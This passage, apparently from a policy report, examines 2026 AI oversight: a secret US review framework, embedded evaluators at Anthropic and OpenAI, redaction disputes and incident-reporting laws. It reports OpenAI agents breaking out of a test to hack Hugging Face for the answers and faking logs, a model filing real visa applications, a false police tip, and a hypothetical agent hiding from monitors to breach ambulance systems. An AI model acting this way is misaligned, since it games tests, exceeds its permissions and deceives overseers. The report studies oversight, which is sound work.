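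Critics on both the left and the right object to the framework's secrecy. More than two dozen organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy would damage public trust and entrench the most powerful companies. Stan (2026) similarly argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy gives an advantage to the large companies that have read the rules. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's release under freedom of information law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

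Secrecy could also reduce what the government learns. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. A small developer with a dangerous model might stay away because it could not find out what it was agreeing to. Customers would also be poorly informed. If a company announced that the government had reviewed its model, they would not know whether experts had spent a month attacking it or had held a short meeting.

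### Exclusive access and the public record

A government that tests a model alone might well learn more about it. As the earlier calculation about leaks showed, a developer has more reason to disclose a secret when fewer people will receive it. American officials can also draw on classified knowledge that they would not share with foreign testers. Testing time can also be short. The British institute described its June results on Fable 5's safeguards as interim findings from a compressed schedule. An American team that did not have to share the developer's engineers with a British one could probably get more done before the release.

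No public evidence shows that any of this happened in September. Neither Mythos card lists a section of results from an American government agency, even though American organisations reportedly had access to Mythos 5.1. American officials may have learned a lot about the model, or no more than they would have learned anyway.

By asking developers to keep the British institute away, the White House also risked missing faults that only British testers would have found. The institute had been publishing detailed results at British taxpayers' expense, and American officials could read them like everyone else. Those results came from a separate team with its own tests, and a second overseer is worth having for that kind of backup.

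When one government tests a model before another, it does less harm than when it is the only one to test, provided it leaves the other enough time. Suppose a developer offers a model 30 days before release. If American officials finish in 10 days, British testers have 20 days to report findings that could still change the release. If the Americans take all 30, the British can start only on release day, and they can test only the public version unless the developer gives them more access. For a model like Mythos 5.1, which was limited to American organisations, the public version would have been Fable 5.1 with its safeguards switched on.

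The public loses more from exclusive access when the excluded government is the one that publishes. The British institute publishes its findings, while the American order classifies how officials measure hacking abilities. If Britain had had exclusive access instead, the public record might have changed very little. An American promise to publish a summary of each review would therefore protect the public better than a promise to admit British testers with no right to publish their findings.

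## Private evaluators inside the developers

Government testers mostly examine finished or nearly finished models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting private evaluators work inside their offices, where the evaluators could also study how the companies train models and how staff use them before release. These embedded assessments depend entirely on the developers' consent, so they test how much an overseer without legal powers can learn and how much of that it can pass on.

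### From pledges to contracts

The companies' chief executives made the first promises in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control" (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). OpenAI agreed within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give evaluators employee-level access (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

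Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged, in Anthropic's words, to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A developer could keep that pledge without giving them the same access as its employees.

Anthropic announced its first embedded team on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had already reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. Anthropic also named two other evaluators, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

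Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded team can hardly be fully independent operationally, because it works on the developer's equipment and has to stop if the developer ends its access. Evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, whose view was reported by EconoTimes.

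OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the company's controls and whether anyone would notice. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

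METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. METR has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

The table sets out what is known of the terms.

| Evaluator and host | Who chose the evaluator | Who pays | Scope | Access | Redaction |
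|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR took no fee for its November assessment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Close to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic may remove non-public information; METR may disclose that it did |
| SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
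| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power; any fee is unclear | Whether models covertly resist control | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal workings | Unclear; Goodfire plans to publish some findings |
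| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and possibly a test of monitoring | Saved versions of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | On-site review of those tests | Unclear |

In every case the developer chose its evaluator. The laboratory experiments on auditors described earlier suggest that who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays.

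Goodfire is the least like an overseer. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests some independence, but if the public were to rely on its verdict, a firm whose client has tried to buy it would need stronger safeguards than most.

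OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. The company gives evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. METR, for instance, can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access agreed for it, whereas an employee who suspected a problem in another run could investigate it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the programme as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord, and he welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to admit these evaluators.

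### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best-documented case is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. METR therefore did most of the work before Anthropic announced the embedded team, although METR already had unusual access.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

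The most useful evidence included information that no outsider could have learned from Anthropic's products. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and learned when a model had become available to most of the company's staff. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model the company never sells can still help to build its successor, so launch dates alone give a misleading picture of progress. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it still gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

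Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether an answer is right. The team would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the confidence interval understates the uncertainty.

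METR also estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and 80% of the extra progress comes from AI, the other causes alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2 times its old level. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an alternative explanation.

Interviews helped show how AI had this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait weeks for the result, and the idea may turn out to be useless.

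Readers could see only part of this evidence, because Anthropic used its right to redact most of what METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It freely published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions difficult even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

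The missing evidence matters more because it was ambiguous. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The METR team was not unanimous. A reader who saw the same material might reasonably have reached a different estimate, but nobody outside the two organisations can see it. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

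An earlier METR project had avoided this problem. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers, METR reported that, apart from the removals it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The two projects asked different questions, so the comparison is imperfect. But an evaluator with deeper access finds more of the evidence that a developer least wants to publish, so it can learn more while its readers can check less of its conclusions.

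### Two versions of the August report

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had told the public with what the company had written in private. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors, along with Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company added to its products and systems.

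Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

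On the four measures of disclosure, the public statement was accurate but incomplete, much like the partial report in the earlier invented case. The figure of 1.97 is less than two, and Anthropic had some reason to think its estimate was too high. But someone who read only the public version could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that the company thought it might already have passed two. METR noticed the gap because it could read both versions, whereas a second reader who only checked whether each public sentence was true would have found nothing wrong.

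METR's headline figure and Anthropic's figure measure different things, so the first does not prove the second wrong. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared the company's progress with its own past. By METR's numbers, AI raised the pace from about 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times, a factor of roughly 1.7. That calculation leaves out the help AI was already giving before October 2025. The private report is better evidence that the public one left something out, because it records what Anthropic itself believed in August.

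In its separate review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this statement on its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about the July models.

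METR may have prompted that statement, but a company selling shares also has legal reasons to be careful about what it leaves out. The public had been waiting for a fuller account since August, almost three months earlier.

### A parliamentary committee asks for the evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee that covers business and science, sent Anthropic a letter asking for the unredacted METR report by 4 December, or for an explanation of each redaction if the company would not supply it, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

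Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. Her one reason for all the redactions was that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

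Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in private. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

The risk of helping rivals is a strong reason not to publish the evidence, but Byrne's reply shows that White did not explain why it also ruled out a confidential reading. Anthropic could argue that a committee has many members and staff, any of whom might leak the evidence. The company could reduce that risk by letting a few of them read the report on its premises without taking a copy, as Euratom does with sensitive nuclear designs. Neither White's letter nor Byrne's reply mentions this option.

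The committee also had to ask the company, because METR could not publish what Anthropic had redacted. Byrne cites no power to compel an answer in the reply. The committee had therefore learned from METR's access only that the evidence existed. Without METR's right to disclose that there were redactions, Byrne might not have known there was anything to request.

White also mentioned that Amodei had just proposed a legal "speed limit" on how fast AI systems improve themselves. To enforce such a limit, somebody outside the company would need to see measurements of how fast its research was moving. Those are close to the measurements Anthropic declined to show the committee.

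### Bargaining over secrets

Developers had been trying to control what evaluators could publish for some time before the METR report appeared. Reuters reported on 13 October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, citing two anonymous people who knew about the talks.

The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. Both were seeking very high valuations ahead of possible stock market listings, so a leak could be expensive. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

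These fears have some basis. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. An evaluator with secrets from several developers would be an even more attractive target.

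Protecting secrets is especially difficult because the same fact can matter both to safety and to competitors. Suppose a new way of producing training data accounts for half of a developer's speed-up. A risk assessor would need to know this to judge whether the speed-up will continue, and a rival would like to know it to copy the method. A developer that removes the fact may be protecting its business in good faith, but readers still lose the evidence. They also can't tell whether the developer removed a real trade secret or an embarrassment that it called one.

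### The cost of keeping evaluators apart

A ban on evaluators working at two developers at once would protect secrets but make the developers' models harder to compare. If one evaluator finds that one company's model misbehaves in 4% of tests, and a different evaluator finds 1% for another company's model, the first model may be worse or the first evaluator's tests may be harder. The government institutes' joint exercises showed how easily small differences in method change a score. One team running the same tests at both companies would remove much of this doubt.

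METR's spring study covered four companies within one month. Under a strict ban, METR would have had to visit them in turn and, at a month each, would have finished the last company three months after the first. By then, the first company might have replaced its models.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how comparing developers can change a conclusion. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than other developers did. An evaluator confined to one company would find it much harder to notice the discrepancy or choose between these explanations.

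The ban could also make evaluators less independent. Bouvard and Levy's theory suggested that each developer should use only one certifier at a time, so that certifiers have to compete on accuracy. The companies propose the reverse, restricting each evaluator to one developer. An evaluator with a single host would lose all its access if it annoyed that host, whereas one that worked at three companies could annoy one and still have access to the other two.

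The agreements that followed do not seem to include a complete ban on working with competitors, since METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies may still have restricted individual evaluators. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which presumably require evaluators to wait before taking certain other work. Restricting individuals does less damage than restricting a whole organisation, because METR could still send separate teams to the two companies with the same tests and compare the results it is free to share.

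### When employees talk to evaluators

Embedded evaluators learn from people as well as from documents, which is one of their main advantages over evaluators who receive a file from the company. In the invented case described earlier, an engineer might mention the omitted first round of tests over lunch.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information based on what employees say in such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the findings. In the invented case, Apollo could respond to the engineer's remark by asking for the logs of the first round. It could publish the result if it got the logs, but otherwise it could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

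There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a published rumour could mislead readers and unfairly damage the company. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over claims that only its staff can support, such as an account of a decision that nobody wrote down.

Employees also have to feel safe enough to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

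The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged people at the company from openly disagreeing about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job could have required him to talk to METR, and he could still have told METR something that company policy did not allow him to share. No public evidence shows whether he did, or whether OpenAI would have treated a similar breach as seriously if it had not involved an outside evaluator.

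The effect on other employees depends more on which account they believe than on which is correct. Someone who thinks that Korbak lost his job for speaking to METR will probably say less when METR or Apollo arrives. Having a company employee watch the evaluators, as the developers had discussed, could have a similar effect. OpenAI's protocols for the new assessments include rules on conversations with employees. Clear rules could reassure staff about what they may share, but could equally remind them of the penalty for sharing too much. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the new programme unacceptable.

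### Does the next invitation soften the report?

An evaluator that wants further access to a developer has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's record with Anthropic offers a partial test, because METR criticised the company sharply before receiving its best access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of automated research causing a catastrophe was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

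METR objected that a staff survey was too small, and its questions too crude, to provide much evidence about the overall risk. It noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also argued that AI could speed up research dangerously well before it automated the work completely, a possibility missing from Anthropic's argument. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

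Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR also reviewed the expected changes. METR published both reviews and recommended that people read the original. Anthropic could therefore correct its report while the criticism remained public.

Three months later, Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data, and in October it gave METR's staff desks. OpenAI then chose METR too. METR's criticism clearly did not prevent its next invitation, and METR still pointed out in November that Anthropic's August statement could have been more informative.

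Other evaluators may be in a weaker position than METR. METR took no fee for the November assessment, so Anthropic could not threaten its income. METR is also well known enough that a developer would attract attention by dropping it. A smaller firm that needed the money might behave differently, and if a developer quietly chose not to invite a harsh critic, the public would probably never find out. METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict on risk in both May and November. The simplest explanation is that the risk from those models was low, but METR's willingness to contradict the company on the main question remains untested.

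Apollo has provided some further evidence against softening. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's account that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. An evaluator concerned only with its next contract would have kept quiet so early in the project.

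Competition between evaluators does not seem to have weakened their terms on redactions, even though a developer can choose whichever evaluator asks for least. METR won the right to tell readers when Anthropic had removed something important, and Apollo won a similar right from OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what Transluce expects to publish and the conditions under which its staff will work. Few organisations have the skill and reputation for this work, so those that do have some bargaining power. If many more firms entered the market, developers could more easily replace one that insisted on these rights.

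Competition between developers affected their promises more than their contracts. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge within days, but two months later it signed agreements that gave evaluators much less access than an employee has. OpenAI's redaction terms with Apollo are better in one respect than Anthropic's with METR. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, while Anthropic's redaction right covers any non-public information. However, Apollo faces the restriction on employees' statements, and OpenAI can still ask it to remove the evidence behind a conclusion.

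The difference between promises and contracts probably reflects what outsiders can easily compare. Anyone can see that one chief executive has promised employee-level access and another has not, but comparing two sets of rules on confirmation, redaction and the choice of training runs takes far more effort. Evaluators make the rules easier to compare when they publish their terms and report what a developer has refused them. METR is the only named evaluator working with both OpenAI and Anthropic. If it has the same right to disclose redactions at OpenAI as at Anthropic, its next reports will let readers compare how much each developer removes.

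## Reporting to several authorities under different laws

A private evaluator sees only what its contract with the developer allows, but under reporting laws the developer can't choose what to disclose, at least on paper. From January 2027 the largest developers will have to report incidents to authorities in Brussels, California and New York, and the White House has also demanded reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares Illinois's frontier AI law with those of California and New York.

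### What each law asks for

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and it sets more requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that the Act binds every company above that threshold unless the AI Office grants a waiver, and that a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must demonstrate compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

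Much of the routine paperwork overlaps. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine American, European and industry schemes and found the same core in all of them: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it (often with redactions), assesses each model's risks and takes steps to reduce them. New York's RAISE Act requires a more detailed framework than California does. Developers must normally send California a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The European Code goes furthest in requiring outside checks. Signatories must let independent evaluators test each new model unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, and the Code recommends giving the evaluators at least 20 business days.

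The laws differ more in how they treat incidents.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | US instruction of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Federal officials, through a system still in design |
| What counts | Deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen models; catastrophic harm; a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls | Broadly as in California | "Incidents" involving the company's models |
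| Content | Timeline, harm, chain of events, the model's role, root cause and fixes | Nature and date of the incident, and whether it involved use of a frontier model | Broadly as in California | Not specified |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm; then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Immediately" |
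| Publication | No general duty to publish the report | Exempt from public records law; the state writes an annual anonymised report | Broadly as in California | Not specified |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None stated |
| Sharing | National authorities also receive reports where appropriate | Legislature, governor, federal government and "appropriate" state agencies | Broadly as in California | Not specified |

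The European entries about content draw on the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), and the Californian entries about content and sharing draw on Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The European fine can be much larger than California's. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest in California's stricter tier, the European maximum would be at least $15 million, while California's $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. California's legislators had earlier proposed $10 million. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, when they cut the figure they also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

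The American federal duty comes from an instruction rather than a statute. In mid-September 2026, no general federal rule required companies to report dangerous model behaviour (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Listed companies had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it mattered to investors, and every state had a law on leaks of personal data, but alarming behaviour in a test might fall under neither.

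Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling all developers to disclose incidents immediately and fix them. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

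It is unclear how much power the task force has. It described reporting as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it discussed no new laws or rules, although its leaders had warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force may have changed course a month later. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes new advice that agencies should limit companies' liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, but it is a software company's news post and so a weak source.

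### One incident, four authorities

A hypothetical incident shows what developers would have to report under these rules. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer discovers that an AI agent doing routine work for its staff has hidden its actions from the company's monitoring and broken into a firm that dispatches ambulances in France, California and New York. Dispatchers had to work on paper for six hours, and one patient suffered a serious injury because an ambulance came late. Engineers have already shut the agent down, but the developer also sells the model behind it in Europe and the United States.

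On 10 March they learn that the monitoring software had flagged the agent on 15 February and that an employee had dismissed the alert. They finish fixing the problem on 15 April.

Assume that each clock starts when the developer discovers the incident.

| Latest date | Authority | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | White House task force, if its October instruction still applies | That something happened; the content is up to the developer |
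| 3 March, 9 a.m. | European AI Office (2 days, for critical infrastructure) | The disruption, the harm known so far and the model's suspected role |
| 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York (72 hours) | That the developer lost control of an agent and someone was hurt |
| 16 March | California (15 days) | The nature and date of the incident, and that a frontier model was involved |
| 31 March | European AI Office (four-week update) | Progress on the cause, which by now should include the dismissed alert |
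| 14 June | European AI Office (60 days after resolution) | The full chain of events, the root cause and the fixes |

If the agent had still been running and threatening lives, California would also have required the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on 2 March.

New York receives its report 12 days before California does, which is valuable if other ambulance services use the same software. But on 4 March the developer does not yet know about the dismissed alert, so its report to New York can be prompt and accurate and still omit the most important fact. The developer learns of the alert before California's deadline, but it could still report only the few items California requires and leave the alert out. Only the European rules clearly require the developer to report the chain of events and the root cause. The developer would not have to tell either state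 about the alert unless that state asked further questions.

The AI Office would then have information that two American states lacked, and the rules described here would not require it to share that information with them. California may pass its report to the federal government, but Davis Wright Tremaine's list of recipients does not include other states or foreign governments.

A second law adds information when it requires different details, sets a later deadline, or covers a different kind of harm. If the engineers had learned nothing between 4 and 16 March, California's report would mostly repeat New York's. If the agent had deceived its monitors but done no damage, the developer might still have to report to California, because the state's list includes this kind of deception, while the European categories mostly require harm or a security breach. Conversely, if a model violated the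 rights of thousands of Europeans without injuring anyone, the developer might have to report it under the European rules but not to California.

### What happened after the Hugging Face hack

A hack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 tested overlapping laws. During an internal cybersecurity test, the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's answers. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

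At a hearing on 10 August, a California official testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI did notify the European authorities of the same incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is the clearest case so far of a second law bringing information to an overseer. The AI Office later followed up with the formal requests about security incidents described at the start.

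Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident publicly, and the European notification may have contained no more information than OpenAI's own announcement. GovAI adds that the European rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

California's answer also depended on interpretation. Mission Local explains that SB 53 covers incidents outside an evaluation. Kodama and Chen describe the exemption for evaluations more narrowly, as covering tests designed to elicit deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI's test was about hacking. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer's monitors. But under the statute, the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a reasonable official could say it did not. When a law's threshold depends on judgement, a second authority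 with its own threshold is a useful safeguard against the first authority's reading.

The fullest public account came from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to which OpenAI gave access. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Those are the questions a regulator would most want answered, and answering them requires an overseer that the company can't turn away. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation, which does not depend on SB 53's reporting threshold.

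The October disclosures included a case in which even a strict reporting deadline would have made little difference. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, and so before a 72-hour or 15-day deadline would have started. A rule on how closely developers must monitor their agents would have sped up the report more than a shorter deadline.

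GovAI recommends covering incidents during training, testing and internal use, as well as near misses. Three American agencies moved in this direction in October with voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is harmed. The agencies also ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what the agent did. The Hugging Face hack would seem to meet this definition, although it fell outside California's compulsory one.

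### Have the laws changed what developers publish?

In December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and kept its older voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a separate document. Because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, a separate legal document can be clearer about what binds the company, but it can also be more cautious. Readers then have to work out which of the two documents describes what the company does.

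It is harder to tell whether disclosure has grown. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave companies an average of 40 out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. These were the first scores since the European duties began to apply in August 2025. But the researchers had also changed their questions and the group of companies, and the index scores many things that the AI Act does not require companies to make public. The scores were also published too early to measure any effect of SB 53.

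Companies have disclosed more incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Anthropic and Meta also reported cases in which their agents had acted without authorisation. These disclosures came weeks after the AI Office gained its power to fine, but also weeks after a notorious hack, a hearing in California and demands for records from members of Congress. The agents may also have misbehaved more often, so the timing alone cannot show whether the law caused the increase.

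OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has just been publicly embarrassed by an incident may prefer a rule that makes its competitors disclose their own incidents.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state runs a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports in confidence (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).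 If it receives no reports, that could be because the models are safe, developers are not reporting incidents, or the reporting threshold is narrow.

### Several regulators on one case

Regulators' investigations can also overlap. Three cases differ in how closely the authorities worked together, but each involved powers the company could not simply refuse to comply with.

Canada has the most integrated example. The federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT in April 2023, and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined a month later. The four offices investigated jointly, each applying its own privacy law. Because no commissioner investigated alone, it is hard to tell whether the joint investigation found facts that a single office would have missed.

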